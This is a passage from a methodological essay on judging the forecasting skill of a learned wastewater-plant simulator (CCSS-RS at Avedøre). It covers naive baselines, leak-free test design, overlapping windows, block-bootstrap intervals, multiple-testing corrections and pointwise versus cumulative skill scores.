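where ū and w̄ are the averages of the controls and drivers between now and the target time. The evaluator fits one set of coefficients per cell by ordinary least squares on the training period. Simethy and colleagues leave linear forecasting models out of their comparison because the standard ones need regular readings, and filling the gaps would create a false regularity. That is a fair reason to exclude those models, but a separate regression for each cell needs no regular grid, because the evaluator can skip any pair of times with a missing reading.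 For oxygen there is an even simpler opponent, the planned setpoint, since the aeration system exists to keep oxygen near it.

Nitrous oxide at Avedøre is often zero, and one of the simplified versions of CCSS-RS predicted almost none at all times. At 1,000 steps, this version had a lower RMSE than the full simulator (0.102 against 0.143) and a lower MAE (0.075 against 0.107). Relative to it, the full simulator has a skill of −0.40 on RMSE and −0.43 on MAE (author's calculation). A constant zero cannot warn of spikes, so the result reflects the error measures as much as the simulator. Still, anyone who claims skill for nitrous oxide on average error should include an always-zero forecast among the references, along with the median, which is the best constant for absolute error.

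**Sensors that drop out.** If a is the age of a sensor's last reading in hours, persistence has an expected squared error of 2s²(1 − r), with r taken at h + a instead of h. Under the invented autocorrelation above, a forecast one hour ahead has an error of 0.26 s² from a fresh reading and 0.85 s² from one that is three hours old. A simulator that can infer the current state from other sensors has a real advantage when a sensor is silent. But if many test cases begin that way, most of the simulator's overall skill may come from them, and an operator with a working sensor will see less of it. Simethy and colleagues hold the "final context belief state" constant, which is presumably the last value carried forward for each sensor, and that value will often be old because the nitrous oxide record has so many gaps. Damping by the age of the reading as well as the horizon makes the reference fairer.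 With a noisy sensor, an average of the last few readings may also be better than the last one alone. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) finds that even such averages lose to climatology beyond a certain horizon.

A simulator such as CCSS-RS also returns a probability distribution. Evaluators often score distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026) accordingly compares the CRPS of its solar forecasts with the MAE of smart persistence. This comparison favors the distribution. For a normally distributed variable, always forecasting the long-run distribution gives a CRPS 29% lower than the MAE from always forecasting the long-run average (author's calculation), although neither forecast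 uses the current state. A fair comparison would use a naive distribution, such as the spread of past values at that hour.

### Weak baselines in published research

Researchers have reasons to choose a weak baseline, or at least not to look hard for a strong one. The best count of how often this happens comes from a neighboring field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers they found that compared speeds, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, 14 had made a fair comparison and two were doubtful. Nine of the ten most-cited papers are among the 60 (author's count from the published table).

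The review requires that solvers be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the standard method be an efficient one for the problem. The first rule matters because a numerical solver can always run faster on a coarser grid, so comparing speeds is meaningless if the machine-learning solver is less accurate than the fine-grid solver that produced its training data. McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver.

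Judging which numerical method is efficient takes expertise, and other experts might classify some papers differently, but the review gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Its percentage doesn't carry over to learned simulators, because the baselines were numerical solvers and the main claim was speed. The same incentive still applies, though, and papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, which suggests checking the baseline most carefully where the reported improvement is large.

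*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that stock-market forecasting studies repeatedly compare learned models only with one another. It argues that a neural network's RMSE in index points is uninformative without the RMSE of a "same as yesterday" forecast, which is hard to beat on daily prices. CCSS-RS's main table likewise contains only learned models, and the comparison with persistence uses a far smaller sample. Practice seems better in solar forecasting, where the sky-image paper recomputes smart persistence on exactly the samples used to score each method.

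### A fixed set, and the strongest member of it

Before scoring anything, the evaluator should list a few naive forecasts and fit any weights on the training period, then compare the simulator in each cell with the strongest forecast on the list. The strongest can be persistence at ten minutes and the hourly average at 30 hours. Voyant and colleagues similarly ask solar forecasters to use a reference that works anywhere without special knowledge, and to choose the most accurate where there are several. Patel, Arcomano and colleagues (2024) apply a simple version of this in *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model*, where they consider weather and El Niño forecasts useful only where they beat both persistence and climatology.

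For the aeration-plan question, the list might include persistence, climatology and damped persistence for every variable, plus the following:

| Variable | Additional naive forecasts |
|---|---|
| Ammonium | average for the hour of day; same hour on the latest available day; linear model with planned air and inflow |
| Nitrate | average for the hour of day; linear model with planned air and inflow |
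| Nitrous oxide | always zero; median of past readings |
| Dissolved oxygen | planned setpoint; average at the same point in earlier phases |

A simulator should be judged by what it adds to the latest reading and the long-run averages, because the operator already has the reading on the screen and the averages in the plant's records. This may seem to set the bar too high, since a simulator that matches a well-tuned mixture of the two has learned something worth having. But if a simulator with zero skill against that mixture is within the operator's tolerance, the naive forecast is too, or nearly so, and is cheaper to maintain.

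The objection is stronger when comparing plans. Persistence and climatology predict the same future whichever plan the operator enters, so they can't help to choose one. A simulator with little forecasting skill might still rank plans correctly, which needs a different test. Of the reference forecasts here, only those that use the plan, such as the linear model, can serve as baselines for that test.

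A reference can be designed to be hard to beat and still be naive. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined persistence, the recent monthly trend and climatology as well as they could, and chose their predictors to avoid "any pretense of predictive ability" from physics. The linear model with control inputs is less clearly naive, since its coefficients describe how the plant responds to air, so it is probably best to report skill against it separately. Skill against the memory-based forecasts then shows whether the simulator adds anything to the plant's own records, and skill against the linear model shows whether the simulator's 6.9 million parameters improve on the linear model's four.

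Picking the best naive forecast on the test data can make the benchmark unfairly hard to beat. If six naive forecasts were equally good and the test measured each one's error to within about 5%, independently, the luckiest would appear roughly 6% better than it really is (author's calculation). Their errors are usually correlated, which shrinks the bias, and choosing the winner on an earlier period removes it. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues point out that a better benchmark is less useful for comparing studies if nobody else uses it. Publishing scores against both plain persistence and the stricter benchmark solves this, as long as the autocorrelation at each horizon is published too, so that readers can see how much of the score against plain persistence requires no skill.

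## Building the test: held-out periods, known inputs and independent cases

With the cells and naive forecasts chosen, the evaluator needs a test that produces errors like those the operator would have seen. The test also has to show how much of any difference could be luck. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the record by date. The simulator learns from the earlier part, and the later part is only for testing.
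2. Place many forecast origins in the later part (an origin is the moment at which a forecast starts). Work through them in order, refitting the simulator as often as the plant would.
3. From each origin, run a free rollout, which receives no measurements after the origin, and write down where every future input comes from.
4. Score the simulator and the naive forecasts on the same readings, and estimate the uncertainty from separate stretches of time.

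### Splitting by date

Readings two minutes apart are nearly identical. If an evaluator assigned readings to training and testing at random, almost every test reading would have training readings just before and after it, and a simulator could score well by interpolating between them. A split by date prevents this, but information from the test period can still leak in if, for example, the evaluator computes the hourly averages for climatology, or the scaling of the inputs, from the whole record.

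Design choices can also leak information from the test period into the model. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that forecast skill is inflated when developers choose a model's architecture, features or thresholds by looking at test results, even if the model never trains on the test data. Developers can avoid this by making those choices on a third period between training and testing. Simethy and colleagues describe a two-part split for CCSS-RS, with the first 70% of the record for training and the last 30% for testing. In their follow-up, they add a separate calibration block and fix their decision thresholds before scoring.

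*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) distinguishes the data a model receives at the forecast origin from the data used to train it. Even if an evaluator cuts off the inputs at the right date, a pretrained model may have been trained on later data. The Avedøre record has been public since 2024, so a general-purpose forecasting model pretrained after that may have the test period in its training data.

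A live test separates development data from test data most cleanly, because nobody can have seen the outcomes. *EnergyBench* (2026) runs one for European electricity markets and fixes each entry's settings before its first scored day. Competing forecasts also need to be scored on the same cases. In *EnergyBench*, one model had a pooled error of 0.511 over its eighteen days but 0.443 over the last nine, so a rival that ran only on those nine days would have had an easier test.

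### Moving the forecast origin

Splitting the record once gives only one test period, which may be unusual. The last 30% of the Avedøre record runs from about November 2023 to June 2024 (author's calculation, assuming evenly spread readings), so it misses high summer and early autumn. By the end, the simulator is seven months out of date, and a real plant would probably have retrained it.

Rolling-origin testing deals with both problems. The evaluator trains on everything up to some date, tests on the following month, adds that month to the training data and repeats. This can take a lot of computing time for large models, but CCSS-RS trains in 6.5 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Twelve monthly refits with five training runs each would take about six and a half hours (author's calculation).

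García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, show how much the choice of test can matter. They forecast the daily concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) one to seven days ahead at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain, using 2,350 daily observations from 2017 to 2024. They compared persistence with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and SARIMA, a classical statistical model based on recent values and a repeating cycle, in this case weekly.

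In a single split, XGBoost was trained on 2017–2022 and tested on 325 days of 2023. It beat persistence at all seven horizons, with skill scores between 0.23 and 0.30. A rolling test over 2020–2023 then started from the 2017–2019 data and added a month at a time, for 47 rounds. XGBoost's average skill one day ahead fell to −0.19, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 rounds. Its skill was close to zero from two to four days ahead and between 0.07 and 0.14 from five to seven. SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon, and its average skill was always positive, rising from 0.03 at one day to 0.20 at six.

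The fall in XGBoost's skill is large, but the rolling origin may not explain all of it:

- The rolling test covers four years instead of one, and its early rounds had less training data.
- García Crespi and colleagues give single-cut scores for XGBoost but not for SARIMA. The ranking that demonstrably changed is therefore XGBoost against persistence at short horizons.
- In their published pseudocode, the models see data up to the day before the origin, while persistence uses the reading from the origin day itself. If the real code does the same, the models forecast two days past their last reading when persistence forecasts one. That would depress their skill most at the shortest horizons.
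- The rolling scores are averages of monthly skill scores, which can give calm months too much weight. Suppose persistence has an RMSE of 2 in one month and 10 in the next, while a model has 4 and 6. The monthly skills are −1.0 and +0.4, which average −0.3, but the skill over both months pooled is +0.29 (author's calculation).

The study also covers one station and has no significance tests, as its authors point out. It is good evidence that results from one favorable year can be misleading, but weaker evidence that SARIMA is the better model.

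### Free rollouts

Test code can easily feed later measurements into a rollout by accident, since the true values are in the same file as the inputs. A simple check is to replace every measured state value after the origin with random numbers and run the rollout again. If the predictions change, the rollout is using later measurements.

The evaluator also needs a rule for rollouts that fail. At Agtrup, a second Danish treatment plant, Simethy and colleagues trained CCSS-RS four times and scored each version on ten test windows. One version produced non-finite numbers on five of its ten windows. They excluded those five and disclosed that the remaining scores overstate the model's accuracy, because the failed windows were the harder ones. Operators still have to run the plant during hard periods, so if they would fall back on the latest reading whenever the simulator fails, the evaluator can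 score persistence for the failed windows and publish the failure rate beside the result.

### Which future inputs the simulator receives

In a test on old data, the evaluator has the recorded future values of both the control inputs and the outside drivers. Supplying the recorded values is fair for control inputs the operator planned in advance, but too generous for inflow, since nobody at the plant knows tomorrow's rain exactly. Simethy and colleagues define the simulator's input as a forecast of the outside drivers, but their test treats all future inputs as known and supplies the recorded values.

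Some inputs are hard to classify. According to *Time Series Dataset for Modeling and Forecasting of N2O in Wastewater Treatment*, the Avedøre control system runs the alternating process according to the measured ammonium, nitrate and oxygen. The recorded future valve positions and phase changes may therefore contain information about the concentrations the simulator is supposed to predict. For example, if high ammonium makes the system extend an aerated phase, a long aerated phase in the recorded "plan" is a clue that ammonium was high. Blower airflow, which CCSS-RS treats as an outside driver, has the same problem, because the aeration system supplies more air when the tanks need more oxygen.

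| Future input | Known when the forecast starts? | Fair value in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Hour and weekday | yes | calendar |
| Oxygen setpoint | yes, if the operators keep to the plan | the plan as written beforehand |
| Valve positions, phase changes | only partly, since the control system adjusts them | planned schedule, or a simulation of the control system |
| Blower airflow | no | forecast |
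| Inflow, water temperature | no | forecast issued before the origin |

An archived forecast is the best substitute for a recorded driver. *Evaluating Time Series Models for Urban Wastewater Management* (2025) uses archived rain forecasts to predict how full a sewer overflow basin in Duisburg, Germany, will be. The archive has to contain the forecasts as they were issued before the forecast origin. An archive that keeps only the newest forecast for each hour is more accurate than anything the operator could have had a day ahead.

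Where no archive exists, the evaluator can feed the simulator a naive forecast of the driver, such as the average inflow for that hour, or add errors to the recorded values. *SLiDE* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model for systems with known inputs, adds random noise to the future inputs, with a standard deviation half that of the input, and retrains every model on the noisy inputs. On one benchmark, two models that had beaten SLiDE with clean inputs fell behind it. A ranking can therefore depend on whether the inputs are clean. Random noise is a rather gentle test, though, because errors that are independent from step to step largely cancel in a tank that responds slowly, while real forecast errors last for hours, as when a storm arrives late.

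Errors in forecasts of outside drivers could matter a good deal for wastewater. In the follow-up's model of Agtrup, the average coefficient size is 6.24 for outside drivers and 0.46 for control inputs, though this is only a rough guide because coefficient sizes depend on how the inputs are scaled. At Avedøre, the operating regimes that the follow-up simulator learned have an association of 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the plant's storm-water signal. A simulator that relies so heavily on inflow will probably do worse when it is given forecast inflow instead of actual inflow.

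Running the test twice, once with recorded drivers and once with forecast drivers, would show how much worse the simulator does with forecast ones. The first score measures how well the simulator has learned the plant's response, and the second measures the performance the operator will get. *Sparse-Observation Atmospheric Thermal Forecasting with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Goodarzvand Chegini, Shivanian and colleagues, 2026) runs only the first test. It supplies a temperature model with the recorded future wind and humidity, and correctly calls the results "conditional" hindcasts, as distinct from operational forecasts. It also gives one of the baselines the same future weather, so that the model can't beat that baseline just by having more information.

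### How many independent cases the wastewater test contains

The test period at Avedøre has about 272,000 time steps. Each test window needs 512 steps of history and 1,000 steps of rollout, and can start at any step, which gives 270,532 candidates. Simethy and colleagues kept only the 11,839 windows (4.4%) in which all 1,000 rollout steps were fully observed. They scored 10,000 of these for the main comparison between models, 5,000 for the curves of error against horizon, and 64 for the comparison with persistence.

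Ten thousand overlapping windows provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent ones. Two windows that start one step apart share 999 of their 1,000 rollout steps, so the second adds almost nothing. At most about 270 non-overlapping 1,000-step rollouts fit into the test period (author's calculation). Fewer are usable because at least 43% of the sensor readings are missing. If that share also holds in the test period, no more than 57% of the steps can be fully observed, which leaves room for at most about 155 separate rollouts.

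The true number of non-overlapping cases could be much lower. If missing readings were scattered at random, a run of 1,000 complete steps would practically never occur, so the gaps must come in long blocks, with the usable windows clustered between them. If all 11,839 windows came from one unbroken stretch, that stretch would hold only 12 non-overlapping rollouts. The test therefore contains between 12 and 155 non-overlapping cases (author's calculation). The 64 windows in the persistence comparison, drawn at random, would cover at most about 50 of them.

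(The step count also fits badly with two-minute sampling. Two years contain about 526,000 two-minute steps, not 906,815, so the average 1,000-step window in the record must last nearer 19 hours than 33.)

Simethy and colleagues computed 95% intervals for their error curves by bootstrapping, that is, by drawing windows at random with replacement 3,000 times and seeing how much the average changed. They describe the intervals as "negligibly narrow". That is what one would expect if the procedure treats 5,000 overlapping windows as separate cases. The RMSE of individual windows has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, judging from the spread they report for easier and harder windows. The half-width of the interval then depends on the number of cases (author's calculation):

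| Independent cases assumed | 95% interval around the average RMSE |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±0.006 |
| 155 | ±0.03 |
| 12 | ±0.13 |

The gap of about 0.3 between CCSS-RS and its two simplified versions probably holds even in the last row. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the 0.037 rise in RMSE, from 0.708 to 0.745, when regime switching was removed. Testing both versions on the same windows helps because a hard window is usually hard for both, so the difference between their errors varies less than either error alone.

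*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measured the effect of overlap for models that recognize human activities from wearable sensors. Windows with 75% overlap gave about four times as many test cases as non-overlapping ones, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. In simulations with two equally good models, a test that treated the windows as independent found a difference 16.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. These numbers come from a different task and won't carry over exactly to Avedøre, but neighboring candidate windows there overlap by 99.9%.

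Overlapping windows are still useful. *QuitoBench* (2026) uses hundreds or thousands per data series, and argues that a benchmark with only one or two long windows depends too much on where they start. This is a fair point about the average error, so an evaluator can use every window to estimate that average, then use separate stretches of time to estimate its uncertainty.

### What fully observed windows leave out

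The 4.4% of windows that survive the filter may not be typical. Readings go missing at Avedøre when staff service or replace a sensor, and the plant's data platform also marks a reading as bad when its value stays constant for a fixed period. If Simethy and colleagues treated marked readings as missing, the filter would remove calm periods, such as long runs of zero nitrous oxide, where persistence does best. That would tend to inflate the simulator's skill relative to persistence, though the more variable periods that remain may also be harder for the simulator, so the net effect is uncertain.

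The evaluator can check whether the usable windows are representative by comparing them with the rest of the test period on quantities available for both, such as the season and the share of time in storm-water mode. Inflow is less useful because *STDiff* (2025) finds that 46% of inflow values are missing from the raw record.

A better solution is to drop the requirement for 1,000 complete steps in a row. To score ammonium eight hours ahead, the evaluator needs one ammonium reading eight hours after the origin, even if the nitrate sensor wasn't working or ammonium was missing at hour 20. Scoring each variable at each horizon on every available reading would use far more of the record. Readings would still be missing for reasons connected with the plant's condition, but the requirement makes that problem much worse.

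### Intervals from blocks of time

A block bootstrap repairs the interval by resampling stretches of time instead of single windows. For one cell it works as follows:

1. Put the squared errors of the simulator and the naive forecast in order of time.
2. Cut the test period into blocks, each longer than the time over which errors stay related. For 33-hour rollouts a week is a reasonable start.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as long as the original. Use the same blocks for both forecasts.
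4. Compute the skill score from the new sample.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

Step 3 keeps the two forecasts together because they face the same weather. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, likewise keep all eight regions of Bangladesh together when they draw 12-month blocks, since a drought usually affects several regions at once. Seven months at Avedøre contain about 31 one-week blocks, which is enough for a rough interval. The evaluator should repeat the calculation with two-week blocks. If the interval becomes clearly wider, the one-week blocks were too short.

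The Diebold–Mariano test asks a narrower question: could the average difference in error between two forecasts be due to chance? Let $d_t$ be the simulator's squared error minus the naive forecast's squared error at origin $t$, and $\bar d$ the average over $T$ origins. The statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{LR}/T}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{LR} = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\gamma_k,$$

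where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_k$ its covariance with its own value $k$ origins earlier. Without the sum, this is an ordinary test of whether an average differs from zero. The sum makes the variance larger when neighboring differences resemble each other. A clearly negative DM favors the simulator.

Suppose there are 100 origins, and the differences have an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the origins as unrelated gives a DM of −2.0 and a two-sided p-value just under 0.05. But if the differences have a correlation of 0.4 at one origin apart and 0.16 at two, and K is 2, the variance grows by a factor of 1.64. DM shrinks to −1.56 and the p-value rises to about 0.12 (author's calculation), so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

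K has to be large enough to cover the overlap between forecasts. With hourly origins and a 33-hour horizon, forecasts up to 32 origins apart share some of the same hours, so K should be at least 32. The test isn't worth running with very few origins. Goodarzvand Chegini and colleagues left out significance tests because each of their periods had only four origins, and thousands of neighboring grid cells could not make up for having so few.

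### Repeated training runs

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values, and the random seed is the number that fixes them. Changing only the seed can produce a noticeably different simulator. In the follow-up, Simethy and colleagues trained CCSS-RS and a more interpretable version of it with ten seeds each. On average the two differed by less than 1%, but for individual seeds the interpretable version's error ranged from 9% lower to 17% higher. Training each model only once could therefore have made either one look better. They conclude that researchers should fix the list of seeds before the evaluation.

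Their seeds also change which test windows are drawn, and each run has only ten. The spread across seeds therefore mixes variation from training with variation in how hard the windows are. Keeping the windows fixed while changing the seed would separate the two.

Extra seeds don't add test cases. Ten simulators run on the same seven months are all tested on the same storms, so an evaluator who multiplies seeds by windows to get the sample size will again get an interval that is too narrow. The variation between seeds does show how much the simulator might change at its next retraining. If the plant will use one particular trained version, the skill of that version is the relevant number, and the plant should repeat the test after each retraining.

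### Testing dozens of cells at once

An evaluator who checks five variables at ten horizons has 50 cells. Suppose the simulator's true skill is exactly zero in all of them. Some cells will still look good by chance. With independent cells, the numbers are (author's calculation):

| Rule for passing a cell | Expected false passes out of 50 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| skill score above zero | 25 | almost 100% |
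| test in the simulator's favor, 5% false-pass rate | 2.5 | 92% |
| same test with the rate inflated to 17% by overlapping windows | 8.5 | almost 100% |
| test with a 0.1% false-pass rate | 0.05 | 5% |

A useless simulator would therefore be expected to produce two or three "significant" successes in a table of 50 skill scores. In practice neighboring cells are related, because a simulator that is lucky with ammonium at hour 10 is probably also lucky at hour 11. This doesn't change the expected number of false passes, but it makes them cluster, so a run of eight good hours may be a single piece of luck.

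The last row of the table is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection and is never stricter. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Simethy and colleagues use it when comparing four alternatives to one of their decision rules. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false passes among the cells that pass. The evaluator finds the largest rank $i$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,i/50$ and passes every cell up to that rank.

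Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0015, 0.004 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. Five cells pass without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm–Bonferroni. Holm–Bonferroni, the stricter method, seems right for a cell where a false pass could lead to a permit breach. Benjamini–Hochberg is probably enough for a first look at which variables deserve more work.

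With only 12 independent cases, a cell would need a very large advantage over the naive forecast to pass a threshold as strict as 0.1%, so many cells with real skill would fail. A failure would then be inconclusive rather than evidence that the simulator is no better than the naive forecast.

Testing fewer cells helps more than any correction. The aeration question produced five rows. If the evaluator tests each row once, for example ammonium averaged over hours 4 to 12, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. Alternatively, the evaluator can test all 50 cells at 5% and retest the ones that pass on a later period that nobody has examined. Of the 2.5 false passes expected in the first round, only about 0.13 would also pass the second.

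## Computing skill for each variable at each horizon

For every forecast origin, the test records the simulator's predictions, the naive forecasts and the readings that came in later. The evaluator has to reduce these records to one skill score for each variable at each horizon, and small choices about averaging can change the sign of a score.

### Filling in the table

For one state variable at one horizon, the steps are:

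1. List every origin for which a reading exists at that horizon, and use the same list for all forecasts. Where the simulator crashed, enter the operators' fallback forecast.
2. Compute the simulator's error and each naive forecast's error at each origin.
3. Average the errors over the origins, separately for each forecast.
4. Divide the simulator's average by that of the strongest naive forecast, and subtract the result from one.
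5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on resampled blocks of time to get an interval.
6. Record the score, the interval, both errors, the name of the naive forecast and the number of separate blocks.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$SS(v,h) = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\text{model}}_{i}(v,h)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\text{naive}}_{i}(v,h)},$$

where $v$ is the variable, $h$ the horizon and $e_i$ the error at origin $i$. For RMSE the errors are squared, and each average gets a square root before the division. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, use the same order for a weather model at ECMWF, the European weather centre: they average over places and forecast cases first, and only then take the ratio. A separate ratio for each origin would be unusable, because persistence is sometimes exactly right and its error is then zero.

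Part of the finished table might look like this (all numbers invented):

| Variable | Hours ahead | Simulator RMSE | Strongest naive forecast | Its RMSE | Skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium, mg/L | 1 | 0.55 | damped persistence | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.22 to +0.01 |
| Ammonium, mg/L | 8 | 0.80 | average for the hour | 1.00 | +0.20 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| Ammonium, mg/L | 24 | 1.05 | average for the hour | 1.10 | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.15 |
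| Suspended solids, g/L | 8 | 0.30 | persistence | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.85 to −0.20 |

The simulator has skill for ammonium at hour 8 and none for solids. At hours 1 and 24 the interval includes zero, so the entry is "undecided". The raw errors belong in the table too, because a forecast can have skill and still be too inaccurate to use. An operator who can accept an ammonium error of only 0.5 mg/L can't use the prediction for hour 8, even though it beats every naive forecast.

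The way errors are averaged over test windows can change the sign of the skill. Simethy and colleagues compute an RMSE for each window and then average over the windows, which differs from pooling all the squared errors. Suppose a simulator has an RMSE of 0.2 in one window and 1.0 in another, and persistence has 0.65 in both. Averaging over windows gives the simulator an RMSE of 0.60 and a skill of +0.08. Pooling gives it 0.72 and a skill of −0.11, because squaring gives the bad window more weight (author's calculation). Either method is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

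### When squared, absolute and probabilistic skill disagree

Rare large misses can give MAE and RMSE skill opposite signs. Suppose persistence misses by 1 in each of ten cases, while the simulator misses by 0.5 nine times and by 4 once. The simulator's MAE is 0.85, a skill of +0.15, but its RMSE is 1.35, a skill of −0.35. An operator who wants a good estimate of average ammonium would probably use this simulator, but one whose permit limits every sample should first find out what caused the miss of 4.

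If one model has a slightly lower RMSE and another has a slightly lower MAE, the two may be tied. For suspended solids, CCSS-RS has an RMSE about 1% lower than its simplified version with a Gaussian output (0.538 against 0.545) but an MAE about 1% higher (0.465 against 0.459).

A simulator that returns a probability distribution can also be scored with the CRPS. If the distribution is a set of $M$ sampled futures $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_M$ (an ensemble) and the observed value is $x$, then

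$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|\hat{x}_i - x| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\hat{x}_i - \hat{x}_j|.$$

The first term is the average miss, and the second, which is subtracted, grows with the spread of the futures. With two futures of 4 and 6 and an observation of 7, the average miss is 2 and the second term is 0.5, so the CRPS is 1.5. A single forecast of 5 would have scored 2.

CRPS skill can be negative where MAE skill is positive, because CRPS also penalizes a distribution of the wrong width. For example, if a simulator's errors on a normally distributed variable are 20% smaller than those of the long-run average, its MAE skill is +0.20. Its CRPS skill against the long-run distribution is also +0.20 if its distribution has the right width. If the best guesses stay the same but the distribution is so narrow that it is almost a single number, the CRPS skill is −0.13 (author's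 calculation).

CRPS skill also depends on the number of sampled futures. If a simulator draws $M$ futures from the long-run distribution, its expected CRPS skill against that distribution is $-1/M$, or −0.125 for eight futures and −0.02 for 51 (author's calculation). The "fair" CRPS that Schloer and colleagues use removes this penalty by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$. *QuantWeather* (2026) compares rainfall forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead and finds that cutting the ensembles of two established systems to a few members made their skill mostly negative.

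Some evaluators prefer the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which heavily penalizes a forecast that gave a very low probability to what happened. NLL and CRPS can rank models very differently. Over all five wastewater variables, the Gaussian version of CCSS-RS came second of five models on CRPS (0.523) and last on NLL (6.65). For nitrous oxide alone, its NLL was 13.7, against 0.47 for the full model, because it always predicted almost no nitrous oxide with near certainty. CRPS penalized it only for the size of each miss, and most misses were small. NLL is therefore also useful to an operator who wants warnings of spikes.

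### Error at a horizon and error up to it

The error published for a horizon is often an average over every step up to that horizon. A skill score computed from such averages is cumulative, but the table above requires pointwise scores, which use only the predictions for one horizon.

Suppose persistence has an error of 1 throughout a rollout, and the simulator has an error of 0.4 in the first half and 1.2 in the second. The simulator's average error over the whole rollout is 0.8, so its cumulative skill is +0.2, but its skill in the second half is −0.2. An operator who relied on the cumulative score would use the simulator at horizons where persistence is more accurate.

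For MAE or MSE, the link between the two is exact. Writing $e_{\text{naive}}(h)$ for the naive forecast's average error at step $h$,

$$SS_{\text{cum}}(H) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, SS(h), \qquad w_h = \frac{e_{\text{naive}}(h)}{\sum_{k=1}^{H} e_{\text{naive}}(k)}.$$

Cumulative skill is the average of the pointwise skills so far, weighted by persistence error, so it lags behind changes in pointwise skill. If persistence error is constant, a simulator with a skill of +0.6 until hour 8 and −0.2 from then on keeps a positive cumulative skill until hour 32 (author's calculation). In practice the delay is usually shorter, because persistence error grows with horizon and gives later steps more weight.

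Anyone with cumulative errors at two horizons can work out the error in between. If $C(H)$ is the MSE over the first $H$ steps, then the MSE over steps $H_1+1$ to $H_2$ is

$$\frac{H_2\,C(H_2) - H_1\,C(H_1)}{H_2 - H_1}.$$

CCSS-RS has an RMSE of 0.496 over rollouts of 100 steps and 0.661 over rollouts of 1,000. If the RMSE rises steadily between those lengths, the RMSE for the last hundred steps of the longer rollout, or about three hours, is about 0.81, clearly worse than the 0.661 for the full rollout (author's calculation, treating the published values as pooled over windows).

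### Useful horizons at the wastewater plant

Simethy and colleagues define each variable's useful horizon as the longest horizon at which the simulator still has positive skill against persistence and its normalized RMSE stays within one "training-scale unit". Both conditions use RMSE accumulated from the start of the rollout. On their 64 windows, ammonium, nitrate and oxygen pass both conditions for all 1,000 steps, or about 33.3 hours at the median sampling interval, while nitrous oxide and suspended solids fail.

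A horizon for each variable tells an operator more than a single average, but the rule is less conservative than Simethy and colleagues say. As the hour-32 example shows, cumulative skill can stay positive long after pointwise skill has disappeared, so the result for the three good variables doesn't establish that the simulator beats the persistence forecast at hour 30. The test also stopped at 1,000 steps, or 33.3 hours, so cumulative skill might have stayed positive for longer.

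The lag can also understate a simulator's skill. A simulator that starts badly, perhaps because its estimate of the tank's current state is wrong, can have a negative cumulative score for many hours after it starts to beat persistence. The simulator may therefore have skill for nitrous oxide and solids at some later horizons, but the published curves aren't enough to tell.

The result is fairly reassuring for the aeration question, which concerns ammonium from hour 4 to hour 12. Persistence is strongest in the first hour or two, so if a simulator's cumulative skill is positive at hour 12, most of that skill probably comes from after hour 4. A table of pointwise skill would show how much.

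Under a stricter definition of the useful horizon, horizons are tested in order, starting with the first one the decision needs. A horizon passes if the lower end of the interval for its pointwise skill is above zero and its error is within the operator's tolerance. The useful horizon is the last one to pass before any fails, so a chance pass at hour 30 can't extend the range if an earlier horizon failed.

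Simethy and colleagues also used the same 64 windows to test how much the errors depend on working sensors, by hiding the last 360 steps of ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen readings from the simulator. Its RMSE rose by 6.3% for ammonium, 9.6% for nitrate, 3.6% for nitrous oxide and 2.8% for oxygen. Persistence's error would rise too, because its last reading would be 360 steps old, so skill might even go up. If persistence's error stayed the same, the 6.3% rise would eliminate any ammonium skill below about 0.06 (author's calculation). An evaluator who expects outages should give them their own rows in the table.

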